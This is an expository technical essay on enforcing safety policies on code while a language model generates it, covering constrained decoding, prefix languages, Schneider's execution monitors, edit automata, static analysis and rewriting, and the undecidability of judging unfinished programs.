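# Enforcing safety policies on code while a language model is generating it

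## What does it mean to check code while a model is still writing it?

In constrained decoding, a second program, the checker, rules out some of a language model's possible continuations before they can enter the output. It is usually used to produce well-formed output, such as valid JSON (a common data format) or code that a compiler will accept. More recently, it has been used for security. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used it to make models include protective code, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that hard constraints during generation give stronger guarantees than searching for bugs afterwards, because a search that finds no bugs is weak evidence that there are none.

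How much a checker can determine while the model is still writing depends on the policy, the rule that divides programs, or runs of a program, into permitted and forbidden. For some policies, a partial program is enough to reveal a violation. Others can't be decided from a partial program, and a few can't be decided even from the finished text.

### How a model writes code

A language model produces text in tokens, which are units from a fixed, finite vocabulary. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which the common Python word `def` is a single token and a rarer name such as `incr_list` is split into several. The vocabulary also contains the common single characters, so tokens can spell out any ordinary program.

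At each step, the model takes the prompt and the prefix (the output written so far) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end token. The text grows from left to right, and nothing already written changes. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes diffusion models as instead starting from a fully masked text and filling its positions in no strict order. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) therefore tests whether the remaining gaps can still be validly filled.

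Nothing in the left-to-right procedure enforces a rule. Training on large amounts of code makes rule-breaking tokens improbable, but improbable tokens still come up.

### The constrained decoding loop

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, add a check between picking a token and appending it:

1. The model computes the next-token probabilities, and the procedure draws a token.
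2. The checker tests whether the prefix plus this token still has a continuation that makes it a permitted program. If it has, the token joins the prefix and the model moves on to the next step.
3. If it has none, the procedure sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one again, and draws once more. The model need not run again for this.
4. The end token passes only if the text, exactly as it stands, is a permitted program.

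The test in step 2 checks whether the text so far belongs to the prefix language of *L*, the set of permitted programs. This prefix language, *L*ᵖ, contains every text *s* that some further text *s′* can complete into a program in *L*. Since *s′* may be empty, *L*ᵖ includes every permitted program. A prefix outside *L*ᵖ is a dead end, meaning that no further text can turn it into a permitted program.

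*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy policy that permits only sums of odd whole numbers with an even total, such as 5+7 but not 2+2. Suppose the model has written `1+2` and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 for `+`, 0.3 for `2` and 0.1 for `1` (invented figures). If the procedure draws `+`, the checker rejects it because every text beginning `1+2+` contains the even number 2. Dividing the remaining probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, by their sum of 0.4 gives 0.75 for `2` and 0.25 for `1`. The token `2` is still three times as likely as `1`, but the probabilities of whole programs shift in a way that has drawbacks.

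If the model next draws `2`, the text becomes `1+22`. This is not a permitted program, but the checker accepts it because it can still be extended to one, `1+221`. The checker would reject the end token at this point. After the model draws another `1`, both numbers are odd and the total is 222, so the checker would accept the end token.

Tokens don't always match the units of the programming language, which complicates the test. A vocabulary might well contain `2+` as one token, which would finish one number and begin the next term. Ugare and colleagues call this mismatch token misalignment and treat it as a central difficulty in checking grammar precisely.

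With a correct checker, the guarantee follows by induction. Generation starts from an empty text or some other prefix in *L*ᵖ, each accepted token keeps the text in *L*ᵖ, and generation can end only when the text is in *L*. The loop always has an acceptable token available, because any unfinished prefix in *L*ᵖ has some next character that leads to a permitted program, and the vocabulary contains the common characters. The induction does not show that generation ends. Ugare and colleagues cut syntax errors in Python and Go by 96.07% on average, and they attribute the rest to models that reached the length limit before stopping.

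Many systems check the whole vocabulary at once instead of one drawn token at a time. The checker returns a mask, which is a list of the tokens allowed at this step, and the procedure draws only from those. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) treats a fast way of producing these masks as the most important part of the technique. Under random sampling, the two methods give the same probabilities, and the choice between them depends on speed. Mündler and colleagues report that drawing and then checking needs only a few attempts per token in practice, while Ugare and colleagues compute a large lookup table beforehand so that each mask can be assembled quickly. Both methods require access to the model's probabilities and control over how tokens are drawn, which rules out models offered only as a service that returns text.

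### Why a compiler cannot be the checker

A compiler tests whether a text is in *L*, but the loop must test whether it is in *L*ᵖ. Almost every prefix of a valid program fails to compile, for example because a bracket is still open or a statement is unfinished, so an unmodified compiler would reject nearly everything in step 2.

Unfinished code can look wrong for reasons other than missing brackets. In `1 + myString`, an example from Nagy and colleagues, adding a number to a piece of text looks like a type error, but the next characters could turn it into `1 + myString.length`, the sum of two numbers. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example in Rust, a language with strict rules about shared data. A model has written a function in which `tag` is a view into a message. The next line changes the message, after which Rust forbids any use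 of the old view. The model then writes `let prio = tag`. This code can still become valid, because `tag` might be the first three letters of a longer name, perhaps of a function defined further down. Once a full stop follows `tag`, the name can only refer to the old view, and nothing written afterwards can make the code valid. An ordinary compiler rejects both versions as incomplete, so it can't tell which one can still be completed.

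Security scanners have the same problem. Livshits points out that a half-written program which has not yet sanitised a user's input (removed or neutralised anything dangerous in it) may do so a few lines later, so a scanner that raises an alarm immediately may flag code that would have become safe. I don't think this is an objection to checking prefixes in general, since a proper prefix checker tests only whether the code so far can still be completed safely. But when the policy is that input must be sanitised, a safe completion is usually still possible, so the checker has to let a lot of suspicious code through while it waits for the rest.

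Writing a separate prefix checker means repeating much of what the compiler already does. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues count more than 600,000 lines in the compiler-related part of Rust's code, and existing systems for constrained decoding cover only syntax or a restricted part of a language's type rules. They avoid writing a separate checker by completing the unfinished program with placeholders and passing it to the normal compiler.

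### Sound, permissive and exact

A checker can fail by passing forbidden output or by blocking permitted output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both. It is easy to achieve soundness alone by blocking everything, or permissiveness alone by passing everything.

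A prefix checker is sound if every prefix it accepts has a permitted completion, and permissive if it accepts every prefix that has one. In the toy example, an unsound checker might accept `1+2+`, which has no permitted completion. A checker that is not permissive might reject `1+22` because 22 is even, although the model could still continue it to `1+221`.

How much each kind of error matters depends on the system around the checker. Nagy and colleagues prove that their algorithm's output obeys the policy even when the prefix checker is unsound, as long as a sound check of the finished text comes last. Their algorithm keeps other candidate texts and can return to them, so an undetected dead end slows generation but does not let forbidden text through. The basic loop cannot take back a token, so Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues hold that it typically needs a sound check at every step. In their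 own system, where a rejection sends the model back to revise its code with an error message, they prioritize permissiveness. They reason that a missed dead end will surface later, whereas a false alarm makes the model discard good code.

Papers differ in how they use the terms "sound" and "complete". *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that rejects programs it should allow as "incomplete", and several other papers also use "complete" to mean permissive. *SynCode* reverses the terms, using "sound" for a method that keeps every valid token and "complete" for one that rejects every invalid token.

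| Work | Lets nothing forbidden through | Never rejects what is, or could become, permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues | sound | permissive |
| Nagy and colleagues | sound | complete |
| Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues | sound | complete |
| Biagiola and colleagues | sound | complete |
| Ugare and colleagues | complete | sound |

A claim that some method is "sound" therefore means little until one knows which convention its authors follow.

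### Three places for a check

The most common way to check generated code is to wait for the finished program, run a compiler or scanner on it, and return any errors to the model for another attempt. This needs no access to the model's probabilities and reuses existing tools unchanged, but it catches mistakes late. In the Rust example, the conflict is unavoidable by the fourth line, but the compiler reports it only after the eighth. In a long file, everything written in between may rest on the mistake. Checks on finished code can still be strict. *LACUNA* (2026) is a system in which a running program calls on a model to fill in pieces of its code, and each piece runs only if the host language's compiler accepts it at that exact spot. With an optional feature switched on, the compiler also enforces limits on the piece's side effects and on where information may flow.

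The third place to check code is in the running program. An execution monitor watches the program's actions and stops it before a forbidden one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) defined this class of mechanism and explicitly excluded compilers, because they analyse a program's text to deduce all its possible runs, while a monitor observes only the steps of the current run. This narrower view can be an advantage, because Amer and colleagues show that no guard can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform a given harmful action. A monitor that observes every action and can block each one only needs to stop the program when the next action is forbidden.

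A monitor checks the beginning of a program's run, while a constrained decoder checks the beginning of its text. Both work on something unfinished, so it is easy to mistake results about one for results about the other. But code doesn't necessarily run in the order it is written. A function at the top of a file may run last, many times, or never.

### Five policies

Five example policies, from the most literal to the least, cover the ground:

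- (A) The text never calls a named function.
- (B) The program never opens a network connection.
- (C) Every file the program opens is eventually closed.
- (D) What outsiders see never depends on a secret.
- (E) The program is not meant to harm anyone.

Policy A concerns only the code's wording. If the policy is a fixed set of banned spellings, a simple automaton can enforce it exactly in one pass over the text, as Amer and colleagues note. Fu and colleagues use similar constraints, all of them keywords or short templates. The weakness of Policy A is that a program can follow it and still run a banned function such as `eval`, which runs text as Python code. For instance, the program can join two strings to form the function's name and then look it up.

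Policy B is about behaviour, regardless of wording. A program complies if its only network call is in a branch that never executes, and a program with no recognisable network call violates the policy if it opens a connection through a library. In Schneider's terms, this policy is a form of access control, which restricts the operations a program may perform.

Policy C requires the program to close the file eventually. An observer can't say the policy has been violated while the program is still running, because the program might close the file at the next step. Availability, in Schneider's account, is the same kind of policy if it means that nobody is denied a resource forever.

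Even a complete record of one run is not enough to check policy D. Suppose a login page answers a little more slowly when the first letters of a password guess are right. Someone could detect this leak only by comparing responses under different passwords. Schneider points out that this is true of information flow in general, because whether one value reveals another depends on the values the first takes in other possible runs.

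Policy E is a different kind of policy. An archivist and an extortionist could each have a program that encrypts every file in a folder and deletes the originals, and the two programs could be identical. Schneider deliberately defines a security policy broadly, as a condition on the set of a program's possible executions, but even under this definition, either both programs satisfy a policy or both violate it.

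## Which policies can be enforced by watching a program and stopping it?

Firewalls and most operating system protections are execution monitors, which halt a program just before it takes a forbidden action. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which policies no execution monitor can enforce. His theorem is about program runs and does not apply directly to unfinished code.

In his model, a run is a sequence of steps, finite if the program stops and infinite if it goes on forever, as a web server is meant to. A step can be a memory access, a system call or a change in the program's state, and the theorem holds for any of these choices. The model represents a program as the set of all runs it could produce, and a policy as a yes-or-no condition on such sets.

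### What a monitor has to work with

From the fact that a monitor observes only the current run up to the present step, Schneider derives three requirements on the policies it can enforce. Write *p* for the test that the monitor applies to a run:

1. The policy judges each run by itself. A program complies exactly when *p*(σ) holds for every one of its runs σ.
2. A violation is permanent. If *p* fails for a finite run τ, it fails for every run that begins with τ.
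3. A violation shows after finitely many steps. If *p* fails for a run σ, there is a number *i* such that *p* already fails for the first *i* steps of σ.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if violations are permanent, meaning that nothing the program does later can undo them. Suppose a policy forbids a short run but allows a longer one that starts the same way. The program could stop at any moment, so letting it continue toward the longer run would risk a violation. The monitor therefore has to halt the program, which also prevents the run that the policy allows.

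A monitor can enforce a policy only if violations appear in finite time. The rule that every program must eventually stop doesn't meet this condition. Only an infinite run breaks the rule, and at each point of such a run the program might still stop at the next step, so the monitor never has a reason to intervene.

A policy that meets all three requirements is a safety property. A set of runs is a safety property if every run outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in the set. The finite runs that fail *p* are exactly such beginnings. This proves the theorem that no execution monitor can enforce a policy whose permitted runs do not form a safety property. The converse is false, because some safety properties have no monitor that can enforce them.

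Policy B, never opening a network connection, is a safety property. Its bad beginnings are the runs that end with an attempt to connect. Schneider's later slides, *Science of Security*, give a less obvious example of a safety property, that a system must handle requests in the order they arrive.

Safety properties are also easy to combine. Two monitors running together enforce both of their policies, because removing some of a program's runs can't make it violate a safety property that it satisfied before.

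### A monitor as an automaton

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has states, one or more of which are initial, and a transition function that gives the states that may follow the current one when the program takes a given step. If no state may follow, the automaton rejects the step and the monitor halts the program. There may be infinitely many states, as long as one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

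His first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. Narrowed to one secret file, it needs two states:

```
   start
     |
     v
+----------+    read secret file    +----------+
|  UNREAD  | ---------------------> |   READ   |
+----------+                        +----------+
stays here on                       stays here on any
any other step                      step except a send
```

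Here is a run of a small program under this monitor:

| Step the program attempts | State before | Monitor's response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "job started" | UNREAD | allows it | UNREAD |
| Read the secret file | UNREAD | allows it | READ |
| Write to a local log | READ | allows it | READ |
| Send "job finished" | READ | halts the program | none |

The automaton does not examine what a message contains, and it would have allowed the same message, "job finished", if the program had sent it before reading the file.

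Schneider lists the assumptions behind this scheme. The computer must have enough memory to hold the current state. This can be a problem for contrived policies, such as one requiring a variable always to equal the sum of all its earlier values, but he sees no sign that real policies need much memory. The monitor must be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor or hide steps from it.

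Someone also has to define what counts as a "send". A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the automaton enforces the intended rule only if the definition covers them all. For policy B, listing the operations that open a connection is likely to be most of the work, since the automaton itself is trivial.

### Closing files and keeping secrets

Policy C, that a program must eventually close every file it opens, fails the second requirement. A run that stops with a file open breaks the policy, but adding a step that closes the file makes the run comply. Since any run can be continued this way, the policy has no bad beginnings.

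This makes it a liveness property. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines a liveness property as one that every finite run can be extended to satisfy. It cites Alpern and Schneider's results that every property of single runs is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property, and that only the property that permits everything is both a safety and a liveness property.

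Halting the program doesn't help enforce policy C, because the run then ends with the file still open. Operating systems usually close a stopped program's files, but that is an extra action, and the monitors in this model can only halt the program.

Schneider shows the same limit with a shop. A monitor can stop a seller who has received payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting.

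Policy D, that what outsiders see never depends on a secret, fails for a different reason. Imagine a program that holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and prints a bit chosen by tossing a coin. It has four possible runs:

- secret 0, prints 0
- secret 0, prints 1
- secret 1, prints 0
- secret 1, prints 1

An outsider learns nothing about the secret from the printed bit. A second program prints the secret itself, so it has only two possible runs, one where the secret and the output are both 0 and one where they are both 1. This program reveals the secret completely, but the harmless program can also produce both of these runs. A monitor that observes a secret of 1 and an output of 1 therefore can't distinguish the two programs, and if it halts the leaky one at that point, it must also halt the harmless one.

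The example also shows that removing runs can create a leak, whereas removing runs never violates a safety property. Schneider makes the same point with the set of all possible runs. This set complies because nothing in it is correlated with anything else, but some of its subsets do not comply. He cites McLean (1994) for the proof that information flow is not a property of single runs.

Conditions on the whole set of a program's runs are called hyperproperties. Limits on averages are hyperproperties because an average is calculated over many runs. Schneider's slides list an average execution time of three seconds among the policies that monitors cannot enforce.

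### A stricter rule in place of secrecy

A monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces every looser policy that follows from it. According to Schneider, monitors that are said to prevent information flow work this way, by enforcing some safety property that implies the absence of a flow.

The two-state automaton is an example. Suppose that the secret is only in the file and that outsiders see only the program's messages. Messages sent before the program reads the file do not depend on the secret, and the program sends none afterwards, so no message can leak the secret.

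The rule also stops harmless programs. The monitor blocks "Job finished", even though it reveals nothing about the file's contents. It would also block a program that reads a private calendar and then downloads a public weather forecast. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) calls this conservative enforcement. The result always obeys the policy, but the monitor may interfere with runs that already obeyed it. In the terms used for checkers above, it is sound but need not be permissive. At the extreme, a rule that forbids every run guarantees any policy on single runs but is useless.

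Even the strict rule protects the secret only if the assumption about what outsiders see holds. A program could read the file and then try to send a message only if the first bit of the secret is 1. The monitor would halt the program in that case and otherwise let it run, so anyone who can tell whether it is still running learns the bit, even though no message was sent.

### Monitors that hold actions back

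Many real monitors do more than halt the program. Bauer and colleagues model them as edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. Their main example is a market where anyone who takes *n* apples must also pay for *n* apples, in either order.

Suppose a customer's program pays for three apples, browses and then takes three apples:

1. The program attempts to pay for three apples. The automaton suppresses the payment and moves to a state that records it.
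2. The program browses. The automaton lets this through.
3. The program takes three apples. The automaton now releases the taking and the payment together.

If the program never takes the apples, the payment never goes out. If the program takes the apples first, the automaton holds that action back. Unless the next market action is the payment, the automaton issues a warning and abandons the sale, so outsiders never see a partial transaction in either case.

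Whether edit automata can enforce more than safety properties depends on what "enforce" means. Under Bauer and colleagues' definition of precise enforcement, a monitor must pass on each action as it arrives if the run obeys the policy. They prove that if a program can produce any sequence of actions, edit automata can precisely enforce only safety properties. The problem is the same one ordinary monitors face. When a run currently violates the policy but could still recover, the automaton can let it through, but the program may stop there. If the automaton edits the run instead, it changes one that might have ended up obeying the policy. The market automaton reorders payment and browsing in a valid purchase, so its enforcement is only conservative.

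Three years later, Ligatti and colleagues dropped the requirement that actions pass through immediately. They ask for soundness, meaning that the output always obeys the policy, and transparency, meaning that if a run already obeys the policy, the output is equivalent to the input. Their main theorems use the strictest form of transparency, in which the output for such a run must be identical to the input. A market automaton could meet this by holding back the browsing as well and releasing all three actions in their original order.

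With these definitions, they prove that monitors that can only allow an action or halt the program can enforce a property if and only if it is a safety property, it permits the empty run, and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite run complies with it.

Edit automata can enforce more policies, including every renewal property that permits the empty run and for which an algorithm can decide whether a finite run complies. A policy is a renewal property if it permits an infinite run exactly when it permits infinitely many of that run's finite beginnings. The automaton holds actions back until the run so far is permitted, releases them, and starts holding back again. A permitted infinite run has infinitely many permitted beginnings, so the automaton eventually releases every action. If the run is forbidden, the output ends at the last permitted beginning. The exact theorem also covers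 a rare case in which only one permitted continuation remains and the automaton can compute and output it without waiting for the program.

Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. Policy C is a renewal property only if there is a single file. With two files, a program can open both, close and reopen the first, close and reopen the second, and repeat this forever. It closes each file every time it opens it, as the policy demands, but the two are never closed at the same time. An automaton that waits for both to be closed would hold back the program's actions forever.

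A stricter version of policy C, such as requiring a program to close each file within ten steps of opening it, is easier to enforce. This is still not purely a safety property, because a program that stops after eight steps with the file open has broken the rule, but could have complied by closing the file at the ninth. Bauer and colleagues show that a monitor that can insert actions can enforce many rules of this kind if every program signals that it is about to stop. The monitor inserts the missing close action when the program reaches the limit or sends the signal. Programs don't normally send this signal, but a tool can add one before each exit, and a timeout can cover programs that get stuck.

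Holding actions back also assumes that the program can carry on as if they had happened. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where it can't. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply and check what the program does with it before deciding whether to send the message. Nor can it insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it is unclear how an edit automaton and the system it controls should interact in general. The renewal theorem is therefore best read as a result about sequences of actions, which applies to a real system only where something can stand in for the delayed actions.

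### Actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor, even in principle. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because every violation occurs at a definite moment and is permanent. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because the violation occurs when enough time passes, and the monitor cannot stop time. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the rule becomes enforceable, because halting the program also stops the count.

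Basin and colleagues turn this exception into a general theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system, and only-observable ones, which it can record but not prevent. Ticks of a clock are only observable. Two of their examples look alike but come out differently:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this. It observes the failure, counts ticks, and blocks any login that comes too early.
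- If the system keeps running, every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this. Once three ticks have passed without a delivery, only a further tick separates the run from a violation, and the monitor can't prevent ticks. It could have refused the request at the start, but then it would also have blocked requests that the system would have met on time.

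Their main theorem gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. It takes as given a set of runs that can occur at all, and assumes that an algorithm can decide which finite runs belong to it. A policy is then enforceable if and only if:

1. every forbidden run has a finite beginning, ending in a controllable action, that no continuation can rescue;
2. an algorithm can decide which finite runs are the beginning of some permitted run;
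3. the empty run is permitted.

The second condition concerns the counterpart, for runs, of the prefix language *L*ᵖ of a set of programs.

Under the theorem, whether a policy can be enforced depends on where the monitor sits as well as on the policy. If a monitor can detect network connections only from a log written afterwards, connecting becomes an only-observable action. That monitor therefore cannot enforce Policy B, although the policy is still a safety property and a monitor inside the operating system could enforce it.

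Basin and colleagues also studied whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a policy is enforceable. An algorithm exists for policies written as finite automata, but it may take very long in bad cases because the problem is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. No algorithm exists for policies written as pushdown automata, which add a stack and can therefore track nested structures.

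### Analysing, monitoring or rewriting the program

Besides monitoring a program, one can enforce a policy by analysing the program before it runs and rejecting it if it is unsafe, or by rewriting it so that it can do no harm. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares the three methods by what each must compute. It models a program as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that records its observable actions on a special tape.

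Unlike the monitors in the original theory, theirs can predict what a program would do a few steps ahead on any given input, because the first item on the tape is the program's text.

Static analysis has to accept or reject a program in finite time before it runs, so it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read only a limited amount of input in 100 steps, and the analyser can try every possibility. "The program eventually stops" is undecidable, so an analyser can't accept exactly the programs that satisfy it. It could accept only those that stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject programs that stop later.

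A monitor can enforce some policies that no analyser can decide for every program. Hamlen and colleagues use the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts up. An analyser that could decide this for every program would solve the halting problem, but a monitor only has to stop the program when it is about to write there. Policy B works in the same way.

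If the test on finite runs must also be computable, the earlier requirements on monitors give the class of policies known as coRE. A policy is in coRE if some procedure eventually rejects every program that violates it and runs forever on every program that complies. The class contains every decidable policy, since a monitor with the program's text could run the analysis that decides the policy at the start.

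But monitors can't enforce every policy in coRE. A monitor that can respond only by halting the program can't enforce a rule that programs must never halt, even though that rule is in coRE. A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose a program announces that it has finished with a shared resource, and the policy requires such announcements to be true. The monitor can detect a false announcement only when the program uses the resource again. By then another program may have received the resource, and in this example nobody can take it back from either program.

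The rewritten program must always obey the policy, and if the original already obeyed it, the rewritten program must be equivalent to the original. Which policies rewriting can enforce depends on what "equivalent" means. If an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, the only policies on single runs that rewriting can enforce are those that static analysis could also enforce. The usual definitions of equivalence compare what programs do when they run, and no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent in that sense.

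With such a notion, rewriting can enforce some policies that compare different runs. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and a program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. This is close to policy D. A monitor can't enforce it, even by running two copies of the program side by side, one with the file and one without. The copies may behave equivalently without keeping in step, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for one to catch up. A rewriter doesn't need to determine whether the original program complies, because it can change any program so that directory listings leave the file out. Programs that ignored the file behave as before, and those that would have reacted to it no longer can.

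Hamlen and colleagues conclude that the policies a monitor can truly enforce are those that are in coRE and can also be enforced by rewriting.

| Method | What it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | decidable policies | the program stops within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | policies that are in coRE and also enforceable by rewriting | the program never writes to the boot sector |
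| Rewriting | a wider class, which matches no level of the standard ranking of undecidable problems | the program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

Each method in the table can also enforce the policies in the rows above it, except that a rewriter cannot enforce the policy that rejects every program, because it would have nothing to return. This ordering assumes that all three methods have the same information. If a monitor has only the compiled program, which lacks some of the information in the source code, an analyser that reads the source may enforce policies that the monitor cannot.

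Rewriting also has limits. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program must halt on at least one input, if two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs. The proof is by contradiction. A rewriter that enforced this policy could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program *M* ever halts on any input, which no algorithm can do. From *M*, we can build a program *M′* that takes a number *i* and an input, runs *M* on that input for *i* steps, and halts only if *M* has halted by then. The rewritten *M′* must halt on something, so a search will eventually find a number and an input on which it does. If *M* halts on that input within that many steps, *M* obeys the policy. If it does not, the rewriter has changed what *M′* does, which it may do only if *M′* never halts, and then *M* never halts either.

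## What can a checker guarantee when it sees only unfinished text?

Constrained decoding is a form of execution monitoring, since the checker can refuse each token before it enters the text. The results about monitors therefore apply, but they apply to the run of the text generator, whose steps are tokens. When the generated program runs later, its steps are actions, such as reading a file or opening a connection, and the checker observes none of them.

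For the program's actions, the checker is a static analyser, since it must reach a verdict from the text before anything runs. Hamlen and colleagues showed that static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies. Policy B, never opening a network connection, is a safety property of runs and easy to monitor, but that doesn't make it decidable from the text. Take this program:

```python
n = 4
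while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
open_connection()
```

The loop tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and ends only at an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program violates policy B if and only if the conjecture is false. An execution monitor can let the program search and stop it if it ever reaches the last line, without settling the conjecture. But a checker has to give its verdict while the model is writing that line, so an exact checker would have to settle the conjecture.

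### Choosing, withholding and taking back

A checker can enforce obligations on generated code by rejecting the end token until the code meets them, because generation stops only when the decoding procedure accepts that token. A monitor that can only halt a program can't make it meet an obligation.

A version of policy C that concerns only the text requires every line of the form `f = open(...)` to have a later line `f.close()`. The checker keeps a list of the names still to be closed and blocks the end token until the list is empty. This guarantee is weaker than policy C itself, because the `close` line may be in a branch that never runs, or an error may end the program before that line runs. The guarantee covers the sequence of tokens, which the checker controls, and is only evidence of what the program will do when it runs.

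The checker can also steer the model towards meeting an obligation. Fu and colleagues' procedure handles both banned and required phrases, and keeps several candidate texts at once. It extends them with tokens drawn from the model, leaving out any that might lead to a banned phrase, and with the next tokens of a required phrase, whether or not the model would have drawn those. It always keeps some candidates at each stage of completing the required phrases. An edit automaton does something similar when it inserts an action.

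A decoder can also take text back, as long as nobody has read or run it. Edit automata can hold back actions, but only if the program can continue without their results. A language model needs only its own prefix to continue, so a system can hold back an entire program, discard its last twenty lines and try again. But if an agent runs each command as soon as the model writes it, the checker can take back only the command in progress.

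Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studied this boundary for chat text that reaches the user in chunks. His guard blocks a stream once two patterns have both appeared in it. In one example, the patterns are the whole words `color` and `shape`:

| Chunk | Text so far | Guard's response |
|---|---|---|
| `color` | `color` | releases it; the first pattern matches for now |
| `s` and a space | `colors` | releases it; the first pattern no longer matches |
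| `color` and a space | `colors color` | releases it; the first pattern now matches for good |
| `shape` | `colors color shape` | withholds it; both patterns match |

The guard blocks `shape` even though the next chunk might have begun with `s`, making the word the harmless `shapes`. It does so because it checks only the text received so far and can't recall a chunk after releasing it. Frost proves that his guard makes the same decision at every chunk as a full rescan of the text so far would, however the text is divided. The proof covers a deliberately small language of patterns and doesn't show that the patterns catch everything harmful.

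A system that releases nothing until the program is finished can enforce any decidable policy on the text without checking prefixes. It only has to block the end token whenever the text is not a permitted program. However, the model may write a prefix that cannot be extended into any permitted program, and the checker will then block the end token forever. Prefix checks are meant to prevent this, but for some policies no algorithm can perform them.

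### A prefix can be harder to judge than a finished program

Let *e* be the code of a machine that takes no input, written without the character `#`. Let *L* be the set of all texts

*e*#1ⁿ

in which *e* halts within *n* steps. The 1s act as a step count. If a machine halts after exactly three steps, its code followed by `#111` is in *L*, and so is its code followed by `#1111`. Its code followed by `#11` is not in *L*, but one more `1` puts it there.

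*L* is decidable. Given a finished text, a checker can count the 1s, run *e* for that many steps, and see whether it has halted. This always takes a finite amount of work.

Now suppose the model has written only *e*#. This prefix has a permitted completion if and only if *e* halts within *n* steps for some *n*, which just means that *e* halts. An algorithm that could judge every such prefix would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So *L* is decidable, but its prefix language *L*ᵖ is not. Adding 1s doesn't help, because *e*#1, *e*#11 and so on also have a permitted completion if and only if *e* halts.

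When the model proposes `#` during decoding, a permissive checker has to accept it for every machine that halts, so it will also accept it for infinitely many machines that never halt. For those machines, the model can write 1s indefinitely while the checker refuses every end token. A sound checker has to refuse `#` for every machine that never halts, so it will also refuse it for infinitely many machines that do halt. One example is a checker that accepts only machines that halt within 1,000 steps.

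The checker cannot solve this by waiting longer. When *L* is decidable, a search through all continuations of a prefix will eventually find a permitted one if it exists, but will never end if none exists. A checker can therefore eventually confirm that a prefix is alive, but may never be able to confirm that it is dead. An execution monitor, by contrast, can confirm a violation when it happens, but may run forever without confirming that a program complies. *L* fails the condition in Basin and colleagues' theorem that an algorithm can decide whether a finite run is the beginning of a permitted run.

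The example is artificial, but a realistic policy could have the same form. A company might require each function to come with a formal proof that it meets its specification. A program can check a finished proof line by line. But when the model has written only the function, the prefix check has to determine whether any proof exists, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

Nagy and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general whether unfinished code can be completed to satisfy a constraint, even if the constraint is decidable on every finished program. They encounter this problem with ordinary type rules, since no checker can be both sound and permissive for the type-safe generation they implemented in a subset of TypeScript. Their checker is permissive, so it may accept unfinished code that cannot be completed into a well-typed program.

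One option is to replace *L* with a similar language whose prefixes are easier to judge. Mündler and colleagues point out that if the replacement is too large, the model can still write every program in *L* but may also write some outside it. If the replacement is too small, every output is permitted, but the model can't write some permitted programs. In the toy example, one could require *e* to halt within 1,000 steps as well as within *n* steps, so that judging the prefix *e*# takes at most 1,000 steps.

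Prefixes are sometimes easier to check than complete programs. In C, a program starts running at the function `main`, which may come last in the file. If the model has written several valid functions but hasn't started `main`, the prefix is never a dead end under policy B, whatever the functions do, because `main` doesn't have to call them. Checking becomes hard when the model writes a `main` that does call them. An exact decoding checker needs to decide both *L* and *L*ᵖ, and being able to decide one doesn't guarantee being able to decide the other.

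### What a length limit changes

Every real system has a maximum output length, so a prefix has only finitely many possible continuations. If *L* is decidable, a checker can therefore decide whether a prefix has a permitted completion within that limit. In the toy example, if the prefix *e*# leaves room for 500 more characters, the checker only has to run *e* for 500 steps.

The limit has changed the policy, however. A machine that halts after 501 steps is no longer acceptable. A checker that ignores the limit can also accept a prefix whose shortest permitted completion no longer fits. To avoid this, it has to reserve enough tokens to finish. If closing all open brackets and files takes six more tokens and only six remain, the checker must allow only the tokens that close them.

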